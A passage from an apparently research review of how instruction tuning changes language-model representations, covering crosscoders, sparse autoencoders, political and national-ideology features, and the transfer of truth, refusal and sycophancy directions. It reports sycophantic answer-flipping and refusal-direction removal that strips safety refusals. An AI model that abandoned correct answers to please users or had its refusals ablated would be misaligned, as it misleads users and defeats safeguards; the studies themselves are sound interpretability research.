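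A different training method, BatchTopK, removes much of the problem. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations across a batch of tokens and puts no direct penalty on vector length. This discourages splitting a concept in two, because the split would use two of the limited places.

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the tests. More features passed among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ than in the L1 set, at every threshold they tried.

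They also tested whether the features affected the model's output. They added the features' tuned contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the tuned model's remaining layers, and measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the tuned model's own. Near the start of a response, adding the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest Δ closed 50 percent of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, a high Δ did not identify the influential features.

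*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen models trained on mathematics with their base versions. Most features were shared, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced many that looked specific to the tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced few. The study's crosscoders used an L1-style penalty, so some of the SFT features may be artefacts. The difference between the two training methods is less likely to be an artefact, because the study used the same kind of crosscoder for both.

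### What chat tuning added to Gemma 2 2B

The features that passed the tests in Gemma mostly concern what the user wants and whether the model should comply. Several become active before refusals, but on different prompts. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, while another responds to statements such as "I really don't like french people!" but not to a question about building a bomb. Other features respond to false claims by the user, requests for a summary or a rewrite, jokes, missing information and the requested length of an answer.

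None of the features that Minder and colleagues describe is partisan. The stereotype feature comes closest, but it detects hostility towards a group and does not distinguish left from right. A feature for questions about the model's own experiences, emotions and preferences may matter more for political neutrality. It is strongly active on "When were you scared?" and much less active on "When are people scared?" A user who asks whether a chatbot supports abortion rights is also asking about its preferences, so the same feature might help to produce a non-committal answer. If so, tuning could make political answers neutral without adding any political feature, but nobody seems to have tested whether the feature has this effect.

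The chat template also accounts for much of the change. About 40 percent of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens. When Minder and colleagues used the tuned model's activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else, the output was at least as close to the tuned model's as when they used the most chat-specific half of the features. Comparing the models without the template would therefore miss much of what tuning does, but researchers who use it everywhere could mistake a response to the format for a response to politics.

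This list includes no partisan features, but that is only weak evidence that tuning created none. The study covered the middle layers of small models and did not search for political features. The crosscoder also missed much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, adding the part of the tuned activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap between the models than adding all the crosscoder's features.

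Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs. For example, the base model could already have a feature for balanced prose, as in the earlier encyclopedia example, which tuning makes active on political questions. The crosscoder could represent this new use with a separate chat-only feature, which would pass the tests because the base model's activations on those questions lack that component. To catch this, researchers could compare the chat-only feature's tuned vector with the base vectors of all the other features. A cosine close to 1 would show that the base model already had the direction.

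### National ideology in Qwen and Llama

Crosscoders can find political features when two models differ enough. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, a tuned model from the Chinese company Alibaba. An ordinary crosscoder tends to favour shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces the total error more. So they designed a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves some features for each model and fixes their decoder vectors for the other model at zero. In tests on synthetic data with known answers, this design generally recovered more of the features that were truly exclusive to one model, but also produced more false positives.

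They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chat logs. One of the features reserved for Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Steering toward the feature produced text resembling propaganda, and steering against it produced a more truthful answer. Narrower features covered official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Steering toward it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority, but steering against it had no interpretable effect.

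Jiralerspong and Bricken steered each of the two main features at several strengths on 30 prompts, and a judge model rated the answers. Steering raised ideological alignment in the model that had the feature but barely changed it in the other. The effect remained tied to a specific country, with steering making the models bring up the Chinese Communist Party or American greatness even when prompts concerned other countries.

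A separate exclusivity score tests whether the other model has an equivalent direction. The researchers fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to translate the feature's direction, and steer both models. A judge rates how similar the effects are, from 1 (different) to 5 (identical), and

exclusivity = 6 − similarity

Both national features received the maximum score of 5. But a high score could also mean that the map translates the feature badly, because the map minimizes average error over ordinary text and a rarely active direction adds little to that average. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe the score as a proxy and limit their claim to what the models represent. Llama may well understand the Chinese government's positions without having a matching direction that produces them.

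The Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in every training run, while the American one appeared in two of three runs that differed only in their random seed. Most features in the reserved sections corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers had looked for ideological features because earlier work suggested they might exist.

We can't tell from these results whether tuning created either feature. Qwen and Llama differ in their pretraining data, architecture and post-training, and the comparison includes neither base model. Qwen could have acquired its feature from Chinese news sites during pretraining, from example answers during SFT, or from both. Bladon and Bent found that six of seven models moved towards their developer's side after tuning, which makes post-training a plausible source, but they studied the models' answers rather than their features. Jiralerspong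 and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from.

Both base models are public, so researchers could push them along the same directions. If the base version of Qwen responds as the tuned version did, tuning probably did not create the feature's effect. Researchers could also train a crosscoder on Qwen and its base model, but Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble isolating features exclusive to one model in preliminary trials on base models and their fine-tuned versions.

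### A change specific to Chinese politics

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) report a political difference between a base model and its tuned version, but they don't identify a feature. They trained a copy of one model to reproduce another's activations on ordinary chatbot prompts, then looked for other prompts on which the copy and its target still differed. The paper describes the models somewhat inconsistently, but in its fullest account, the copy starts from the Qwen 2.5 7B base model and is trained to match the instruct version.

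They scored 518 groups of ten prompts by how far apart the activations remained:

z = (group's average score − average for ordinary prompts) / standard deviation for ordinary prompts

The group on politically sensitive Chinese topics had a z-score of 5.0 based on the angle between activations and 4.3 based on their distance. The researchers treated scores above 1.645 as unusual. The same group did not stand out when they compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 2, so instruction tuning does not always have this effect.

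This is better evidence about tuning than the comparison of Qwen with Llama, because the copy had already picked up the tuned model's general habits. But the score adds up differences across all layers and doesn't show what they are. Tuning may have created a new direction, made an old one more active, or taught the model to refuse these questions. The signal was also weaker than in any of Haselhorst and colleagues' test models with deliberately planted behaviours. In one appendix passage they describe Qwen's sensitivity as deliberately installed, but elsewhere they rightly say that such a comparison cannot establish intent.

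### Dictionaries carried from one checkpoint to another

To avoid training a new sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers often apply the base model's SAE to the tuned model. This usually works well by general measures. *Llama Scope* (2024) trained SAEs on the Llama 3.1 8B base model, tested them on the Instruct model with about 4,000 real chats, and found no significant loss of quality except at the last layer. At layer 15, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction increased the prediction error by 0.162 in the base model and only 0.090 in the Instruct model, perhaps because reconstruction errors affect predictions less on chat text. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports similar transfer, again except at the deepest layer, in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

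*Gemma Scope* (2024) applied SAEs trained on the base Gemma 2 9B to the tuned model, using text that the tuned model had written. These SAEs preserved the tuned model's predictions almost as well as SAEs trained on the tuned model itself, but they reproduced its activations less accurately. The paper suggests that tuning mostly changes the weight of existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next token.

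Good transfer therefore suggests that most of the base model's features remain useful after tuning, but it can't rule out a new political one. Suppose a tuned activation has length 10 and includes a new component of length 1, perpendicular to everything in the base dictionary. If the SAE reconstructs everything else perfectly, it misses only

1² / 10² = 1 percent

of the squared length. If the component appears on one token in a thousand, and all activations have the same length, the average loss is 0.001 percent. No general quality score would reveal it.

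A base dictionary also has no entry for a feature that tuning created, so the feature would show up as a mixture of old features or as reconstruction error. A dictionary from the tuned model has no entry for a feature that tuning removed, which is one reason the five policy features that stopped activating in Tam's experiment are hard to interpret.

The choice of dictionary matters for the main political study of this kind, Kabir, Esterling and Dong's *Beyond the Surface* (2025). It compares the "ideological depth" of two tuned models, meaning how reliably they adopt a political position on request and how many political features they have. Steering towards conservative positions made Gemma 2 9B give more conservative answers, while it mainly made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuse more often. Across 126 political statements, 18,458 features were active in Gemma and 4,412 in Llama. For an average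 statement, Gemma had 7.3 times as many active features. Setting 71 of Gemma's political features to zero made it refuse more often on most topics. Kabir and colleagues conclude that some refusals come from missing political concepts rather than safety rules.

Kabir and colleagues state that their Llama dictionary was a Llama Scope SAE trained on the base model. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, lists a dictionary with the same name as their Gemma one that Google trained on the instruct version of Gemma 2 9B, so the Gemma dictionary probably came from the tuned model. If so, the study examined tuned Gemma with a dictionary trained on that same model, but tuned Llama with a dictionary trained on its base model.

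Llama Scope transfers well, so this mismatch probably doesn't explain a gap of thousands of features. Other differences between the dictionaries may contribute to the gap. Llama Scope allows about 50 active features per token, while the Gemma SAE on Neuronpedia averages 81. The totals also include every feature that was active on a political statement, whether or not the feature was political.

The study supports only a modest conclusion about what tuning created. The Llama SAE's dictionary came from the base model, so any political feature it detected in the tuned model has at least an approximate counterpart in the base model. The researchers therefore could not have found a new political feature in Llama. They might have found one in Gemma, but they could not have recognized it as new because they did not test the base model.

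### An experiment that could find a new political feature

A suitable experiment would train a BatchTopK crosscoder on a base model and its tuned version, using text with enough political content. General web pages and chat logs contain little political argument, so a political feature would reduce the reconstruction error only slightly, and the crosscoder might never learn it. Researchers could add partisan writing from both sides, neutral reference articles on the same issues, and political questions with a range of answers. Non-political questions in the same format would help distinguish political features from those that reflect the assistant's usual style.

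Researchers should test both the base and the tuned model in plain text and in the chat template, because the format can change the apparent effect of tuning. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found this for a non-political behaviour in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, which measured how often models abandon a correct answer after a misleading hint. In chat format, tuning seemed to increase this behaviour in four of six models. In plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four, because most of the base models could barely answer in chat format.

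Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 general assistant examples that contained no misleading hints. In chat format, the resulting model followed hints at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. A political study could use a similar control by tuning the base model on a few hundred non-political examples. If the supposedly new political feature is already active in that model, the political content of the full tuning data probably did not create it.

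Several checks would guard against false positives:

- The tests for Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling would remove features that the base model shares.
- Repeating the crosscoder's training with other random seeds would show whether the feature is stable.
- Held-out texts that support and oppose the same policy would show whether the feature responds to stance or only to topic.
- Comparing two tuned models that differ only in their random seed would show how many "exclusive" political features arise by chance. If that comparison produced 20 and the base-to-tuned one produced 25, there would be little to explain.

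*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses run-to-run variation as a baseline in this way, though not for politics. It also aligns the two models' tokens, because added template tokens can activate different SAE features even when the text is identical.

The researchers would then steer both models along the feature's tuned direction.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
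|---|---|
| The direction closely matches one in the base model | Tuning changed when or how strongly an old feature is active |
| No match, but steering changes stance in both models | The base model could already use the direction, even if it rarely activated it |
| No match, and steering changes stance only in the tuned model | Tuning created the feature and its path to the answer |
| Steering has no effect in either model | The feature is a false positive or has little influence |

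Shi and colleagues steered their base models by amplifying features associated with reinforcement learning, and the models then answered 12.5 to 55.6 percent of the test questions correctly. But the test included only questions that the base model had got wrong, so its score could only rise. On a question with four options, switching at random from a wrong answer to another option would be right a third of the time. A fair political version of this test should use prompts on which the base model takes a variety of positions, count changes in both directions, and compare them with the effect of adding random vectors of the same length.

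Comparing existing dictionaries, or sparse autoencoders (SAEs), could be an easier first step. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page describes SAEs for every layer of both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Qwen3 also has SAEs for both versions, but according to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the base SAEs were trained on Qwen's private pretraining data and the instruct SAEs on public educational web pages. A political feature that appeared in only one Qwen3 set might therefore reflect the text used to train the SAEs. Researchers would also have to match the two dictionaries' features by direction and then test any unmatched political feature by steering both models.

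## Do directions found before tuning still work after it?

Only some directions still work after tuning. In experiments on Llama and Mistral models, a direction that separates true statements from false ones works about equally well before and after tuning. A refusal direction from a base model often has little effect in the tuned version. Studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken view, differ on how much changes with tuning. No published study appears to have run the full test on political stance, so these results can only suggest whether political directions would still work.

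### How a transfer test works

A transfer test starts by finding a direction for the same property in both checkpoints, ideally from the same texts, layer and token position. This is usually the difference between two average activations, such as those for true and false statements. Researchers then calculate the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

cosine = (d_base · d_tuned) / (‖d_base‖ × ‖d_tuned‖)

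A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Next, the researchers use the base model's direction as a probe on the tuned model's activations, and the tuned model's direction as a probe on the base model's. Finally, they steer each model with the other's direction. Tam took only one of these steps, applying the tuned model's partisan probe to the base model.

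Each cross-model result should be compared with the direction's effect in the model where it was found. If a base-model direction steers neither the base model nor the tuned one, it was already a poor direction before tuning.

| What tuning changed | Cosine | Base probe on the tuned model | Steering the tuned model with the base direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity along the old direction | High | Still separates the groups, though the scores may shrink or grow | Works about as well as in the base model |
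| Readout of the old direction | High | Works as before | Has a different effect than in the base model, as does the tuned model's own direction |
| A new direction now controls the answer | Low | Misses the new signal | Has little effect |

Even if a direction found before tuning still works well afterward, tuning may still have added an offsetting term, like y in the earlier two-number model, that changes the answers but leaves the old direction and its readout intact. Poor transfer is also ambiguous, because a direction and its readout can rotate together without changing the result.

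The cosine can also be misleading. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained truth probes on several kinds of statement and tested each on the others. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56 percent of the variation in how well they transferred, while a cosine that accounts for how the test activations vary explained 98 percent.

Suppose an activation has two independent numbers with variances of 100 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8. But the second number hardly varies, so the probes give almost the same scores, and the weighted cosine is

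(100 − 0.09) / (100 + 0.09) ≈ 0.998

Steering adds the whole vector, including the parts along which activations rarely vary. Two directions can therefore be interchangeable as probes but affect the output differently when used for steering.

### Truthfulness transfers well

Du and colleagues ran these tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, using short statements on subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements. They found a truth direction from five datasets and tested it on a sixth. For steering, they showed the model four labelled examples and a new statement, then tried to reverse its answer of "TRUE" or "FALSE". For a false statement, the effect is

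effect = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". If steering raises P from −0.9 to 0.7, the effect is 1.6 / 1.9 ≈ 0.84. A complete reversal would score 1.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Test statements | Accuracy, own probe | Accuracy, base probe | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
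|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical elements | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The direction found in the base model worked about as well as the tuned model's own, and sometimes better. Steering results for the two directions were just as close in Mistral's Instruct version and in the Llama version tuned with SFT alone. Tuning seems to have preserved both the direction and the way it affects the model's answers.

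Du and colleagues also copied activations between models to test factual knowledge. Copying from the base model to the tuned one almost always worked, while the reverse often failed. The base model's representations were still usable after tuning, but tuning had also produced some that the base model could not use.

These statements are simple and uncontested, and the prompts were plain text instead of chat conversations. Ying and colleagues studied a more social setting, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected these sycophantic answers with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the tuned versions. A political direction could similarly transfer well on neutral text and poorly in a conversation where the user has taken a side.

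### Refusal transfers less well

To find a refusal direction, Du and colleagues subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless requests from the average on 128 harmful ones. They then removed the direction while a model responded to harmful requests, which should make it refuse less, and added it while the model responded to harmless requests, which should make it refuse more. The table shows the percentage of requests that each tuned model refused.

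| Tuned model | Harmful, no steering | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless, no steering | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | 99 | 79 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 98 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 85 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 68 | 27 |

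Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions transfer only to a limited extent from base to tuned models. The base model's direction did very little in Llama Instruct and Gemma, but the results for the other two models are less clear. Removing the base direction from Qwen prevented most of its refusals, and adding it to the SFT version of Llama made that model refuse 85 percent of harmless requests.

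Even in base Llama, removing the base direction reduced refusals of harmful requests only from 21 to 17 percent, although adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 59 percent. The fact that removing it didn't stop refusals in the Instruct model is therefore weak evidence that tuning moved the direction.

Prompt differences may explain part of the contrast between refusal and truthfulness. The base and tuned Llama models used different templates, and the researchers took their refusal directions from different token positions. But the two Gemma models used nearly the same template, with directions taken from the same layer and position, and the base direction still failed on the tuned model. Format is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

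The SFT version's refusal direction worked better in Llama Instruct than the base model's did. Removing the SFT direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 36 percent, and adding it raised refusals of harmless ones from 0 to 98 percent. Two developers tuned the SFT version and Llama Instruct separately from the same base, and their tuning apparently produced related refusal directions.

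The refusal direction after tuning depends on the training method. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three ways of tuning Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B: ordinary SFT, SFT on written reasoning about safety, and ORPO, a preference method. Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the resulting directions also differed from one another. Ordinary SFT and ORPO gave the most similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.72 in Gemma's last layers. Directions from resampled prompts had cosines above 0.9 in Gemma, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the difference. The paper didn't test steering one checkpoint with another's direction, so it doesn't show how much these differences affect behaviour.

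### Transfer from tuned to base

Refusal directions transfer better from the chat model to the base model. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the chat model's refusal direction could both cause and prevent refusals in the base model. Base models in the study refused 48 percent of harmful requests, compared with 90 percent for chat models.

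A made-up example shows how a vector can transfer from the tuned model to the base model but not the other way. Suppose the first number in an activation represents harmful content and the second represents refusal, and both models refuse more as the second number rises. The average difference between harmful and harmless requests is (2, 0.2) in the base model and (2, 4) in the tuned one. Adding the base model's vector raises the refusal number by only 0.2 in either model, while adding the tuned model's vector raises it by 4. Tuning has increased the difference in the refusal number between harmful and harmless requests without changing how that number affects refusal. The cosine between the two vectors is about 0.53 because the base model's vector mostly represents harmful content.

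This explanation assumes that the base model learned to refuse from ordinary text. But the pretraining data for Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 may have included chatbot conversations, as Kissane acknowledges in comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*. Pythia 12B, which was trained on the older Pile corpus, refused 13 percent of harmful requests in a bare user-and-assistant format. It refused all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, though many of the refusals were incompetent. A base model's refusal rate can depend heavily on the prompt, and so might any direction that researchers extract from the model.

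Some base models may have no working direction to transfer. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found no working refusal direction in an Olmo base checkpoint. It did find one after SFT, and that direction stayed closely aligned with the final model's. Transfer can also be partial. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, steering vectors that improved a tuned model's mathematics also improved its base model's, but only by 28 to 38 percent as much as the base model's own vectors did.

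### Is sycophancy already in the base model?

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, tested five model families on multiple-choice questions with seven kinds of misleading cue. The cues included a wrong answer suggested by the user, irrelevant facts, wrongly answered examples and a fake earlier reply from the assistant. They counted an answer as flipped if the model was right without the cue but chose the answer the cue pointed to when it was added.

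Each flip rate below is the percentage of answers that flipped, out of those that either flipped or stayed correct. The rates are calculated from the published counts.

| Model family | Flipped answers, base | Flipped answers, tuned | Flip rate, base | Flip rate, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,953 | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,222 | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 95 | 5,626 | 6.6% | 50% |
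| Olmo 2 7B | 280 | 7,146 | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,677 | 54% | 24% |

Excluding Qwen, the base models had 0.2 to 4 percent as many flipped answers as their tuned versions. But they had only about an eighth to a third as many usable answers, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference. As a share of usable answers, the base models' flip rate was about 0.7 to 13 percent of the tuned models' rate.

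Qwen's base model flipped more often than its tuned version. Gupta and colleagues note that tuned Qwen 2 models generated some of Qwen 2.5's pretraining data, which might have contributed, but they could not test this.

Most base models flipped too rarely for the researchers to find a direction in the usual way. So they gave each base model the prompts on which its tuned version had flipped or resisted, and tested whether the base model's activations separated the two groups. Question difficulty alone could separate them, so the researchers repeated the test without the cues. In the four families other than Qwen, the cues raised the base model's AUC by only 0.01 to 0.09. The average cosine similarity between the base and tuned directions was 0.04 to 0.10 in those families and 0.19 in Qwen.

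Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuning makes the signal three to five times stronger and changes its direction. However, they use different baselines, comparing the base models' improvement over prompts without cues with the tuned models' improvement over random directions. Measuring both from chance, an AUC of 0.5, gives a similar ratio of 3.6. Across the six types of cue with comparable results, the tuned models average about 0.25 above chance and the base models about 0.07.

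The low cosines are harder to interpret because Gupta and colleagues grouped the questions by how the tuned model behaved. The base model's direction may therefore reflect whatever made those questions difficult for the tuned model. They also did not steer the base models with the tuned models' directions, which would have shown whether the base models could already use them.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and its results suggest a larger role for pretraining. Chen and colleagues used science questions that the model answered correctly until the prompt stated a wrong answer. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's output from a prompt without the wrong answer, and measured how far this restored the correct answer.

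Heads in the early layers carried the stated opinion, and later heads retrieved the answer. The two models shared seven of their ten most influential early heads and nine of their ten most influential late heads. Tuning more than doubled the average effect of the Instruct model's ten strongest early heads, from 0.051 in the base model to 0.116. For the late heads, the average hardly changed, from 0.117 to 0.118.

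### Why the sycophancy studies disagree

Prompt format probably explains much of the disagreement about behaviour. Gupta and colleagues gave the base models the same chat prompts as the tuned ones. When the user suggested an answer, base Llama changed its answer on only 2 of 412 usable questions. Chen and colleagues gave base Llama plain text and replaced "I believe the answer is" with the more confident "The answer is", and it adopted the wrong answer often enough for them to study the mechanism. This explanation fits the earlier finding in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that plain text can erase an apparent effect of tuning.

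The new wording may also have changed the behaviour. A base model that repeats an answer already stated in a document may be keeping the document consistent rather than deferring to anyone. The control that Chen and colleagues ran matches the wording but not the format. They also compared heads only on questions usable for both models, so their results don't show how often each model is sycophantic.

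The same heads can carry an opinion before and after tuning even if the directions in the two models are nearly perpendicular. Replacing a head's output tests whether that head carries the opinion, while a cosine measures how similarly the two models represent it. If tuning rotated a head's output by 85 degrees and the later layers adjusted to match, the head would still carry the opinion, but the cosine would be only cos 85° ≈ 0.09.

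The studies agree more closely on the one cue they share, a suggested answer. Gupta and colleagues found that this cue produced by far the clearest signal in the base models, with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.83 after tuning. Measured from chance (0.5), the signal was about 1.7 times as strong after tuning. For this kind of sycophancy, both studies suggest that tuning amplified something the base model already had. The other cues were barely detectable before tuning, and Chen and colleagues did not test them on the base model.

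### Supreme Court principles

The experiment closest to politics comes from an informal forum report on 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how much each majority opinion relied on five principles: free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism, and privacy or liberty. Base and tuned models from several families then read the facts of each case, the legal question and the list of principles, and had to decide how the court should rule.

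The author fitted linear regressions to predict the scores from the activation at the prompt's last token. In every tuned model except Qwen 2.5 32B, the predictions beat those from randomly shuffled scores more than 99 percent of the time. They did not do so consistently in any of the base models.

This may not contradict the truthfulness results, even though tuning seems to have created representations of legal principles. A tuned model prepares its answer at the last token of a question. A base model may represent free expression while reading about a banned newspaper but not carry that information to the end of the prompt. Taking activations from the description of the case would help distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to prepare an answer.

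With only 49 cases and thousands of numbers in each activation, the regression could also easily miss a real signal. The cases are famous, so a successful prediction may depend on the model recalling the actual opinion. The author fitted a separate regression to each model and did not test the base model's regression on the tuned model, so the experiment did not measure whether a direction found before tuning still works after it.

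The interventions gave mixed results. Copying activations from the tuned model into the base model produced the expected principles in Gemma 2 27B, but most other base models still wrote incoherent text. The author also steered tuned Gemma towards a principle in 25 tests. The principle newly appeared in 11 answers and became less prominent in 4. Steering away from a principle removed it from 5 answers but made it more prominent in 7.

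Even if the result were reliable, it would be more about whether a principle is relevant than about political stance. For example, two judges can agree that a case is about free expression and still vote on opposite sides.

### What this suggests about politics

Tuning may affect a model's political knowledge differently from its tendency to avoid taking sides. Knowing which party supports a policy, or how a conservative columnist would argue for it, resembles knowing whether a statement is true. A base model needs this knowledge to predict political text, and an assistant still needs it to explain a debate. Declining to take a side is more like refusal, because assistants do it habitually but it is absent from most pretraining text.

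This suggests that directions representing who holds which view should work in both the base and the tuned model, whichever one they were found in. A direction for declining to take sides should work poorly in the tuned model if it was found in the base model, although one found in the tuned model may work in the base model. Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis.

The comparison with refusal has limits. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that steering along four distinct directions produces different styles of refusal, so political reticence need not share a direction with safety refusals. Recent models also seldom refuse political requests. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found such refusals rare throughout its tests. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), five leading models refused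 only 1 to 10 percent of requests, but when the user had asked for one side, they added opposing views unprompted in 27 to 42 percent of cases. Base models are trained on many balanced overviews in encyclopedias, so a direction for this kind of neutrality might transfer better than one for refusal.

The side a model's answers favour is different from both its knowledge and its reticence, so neither comparison fits it well. The sycophancy results suggest that tuning could amplify an existing lean, but they concern deference to a stated answer, and tuning may affect a model's own political lean differently.

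Researchers could test the knowledge half of the hypothesis by training a probe on the base model to identify which side holds a given view, then testing it on new authors and issues. This half would be wrong if the probe scored near chance on the tuned model while a probe newly trained on the tuned model worked well, with both models reading the same plain text. The Supreme Court result would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis if the base models still showed no trace of the principles at the words describing each case.

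To test political reticence, researchers could give the base model example dialogues in which some answers take a side and others decline to. They could then extract a direction from the difference between the two kinds of answers and confirm that it changes the base model's answers. If this direction worked as well in the tuned model as one extracted from the tuned model itself, political reticence would not follow the pattern of refusal in Llama Instruct and Gemma.

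## Does tuning change what a model represents or how its answers use it?

In the experiments that test this most directly, tuning mainly changed how a model's answers used information the model already represented. In several cases it changed the representation too. The models had to judge whether an AI wrote a text and whether a statement was true, and none of the experiments concerned politics.

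Laubrock chose these judgments because they have known correct answers. A researcher can score a probe and the model's own answers against the same answer key to find out whether information is missing from the activations or present but unused. The study covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Qwen3 8B, Olmo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B) and their tuned versions. In the main comparisons, both versions received the same plain-text prompt, so prompt format cannot explain the differences between them.

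### Sensitivity and bias

A model can misjudge who wrote a text because it cannot tell the two kinds of text apart, or because it leans towards one answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judges, measures these faults separately. Let H be the share of AI-written texts that a judge calls AI-written, and F the share of human texts that it wrongly calls AI-written. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The standard formulas, which *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies to refusals, are

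sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

| Made-up judge | H | F | d′ (rounded) | c (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and balanced | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Equally sensitive, but quick to answer "AI" | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Inverted | 16% | 84% | −2 | 0 |

Laubrock calculated d′ from graded preferences instead of final answers. Each text's score is the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human", and

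d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

where the AUC measures how often AI texts outscore human ones, so ranking at chance (0.5) gives a d′ of 0.

A bias towards one answer cannot make this d′ negative. Suppose an AI text scores −1 and a human text +1. A strong bias might subtract 5 from both, giving −6 and −4, but the human text would still score higher. A negative d′ therefore means that whatever distinguishes human texts pushes the model towards answering "AI", not that it gave many wrong answers. In 23 of 36 conditions, the models gave the same answer to more than 95 percent of the texts, and only the graded scores showed how they ranked the texts.

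### Judging who wrote a text

Laubrock used 300 German chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Probes two thirds of the way through the network separated AI from human texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well, so the wording of the AI and human texts differed in ways that were easy to detect.

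The models' answers made little use of these clues, and tuning usually made the answers worse. It lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 0.34 across the six model families (95 percent interval 0.11 to 0.56). Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries, and Qwen3 8B's fell from −0.36 to −1.01 on the newspaper segments. The average drop was similar, 0.29, across three wordings of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop with all three.

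Tuning also changed how much the models' judgments depended on the stated share of AI-written texts. Laubrock told them that either 20 or 80 percent of the texts were AI-written. Going from 20 to 80 percent raises the odds that a text is AI-written from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so a judge who believed the figures would shift its log-odds by ln 16 ≈ 2.77. The base models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six tuned models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of the increase came from the tuned models giving more extreme scores in general.

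### Judging negated statements

Tuning had the opposite effect on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The highest measurable d′ in this test was 4.54, a score that means the probe or model ranked nearly every true statement above its false counterpart.

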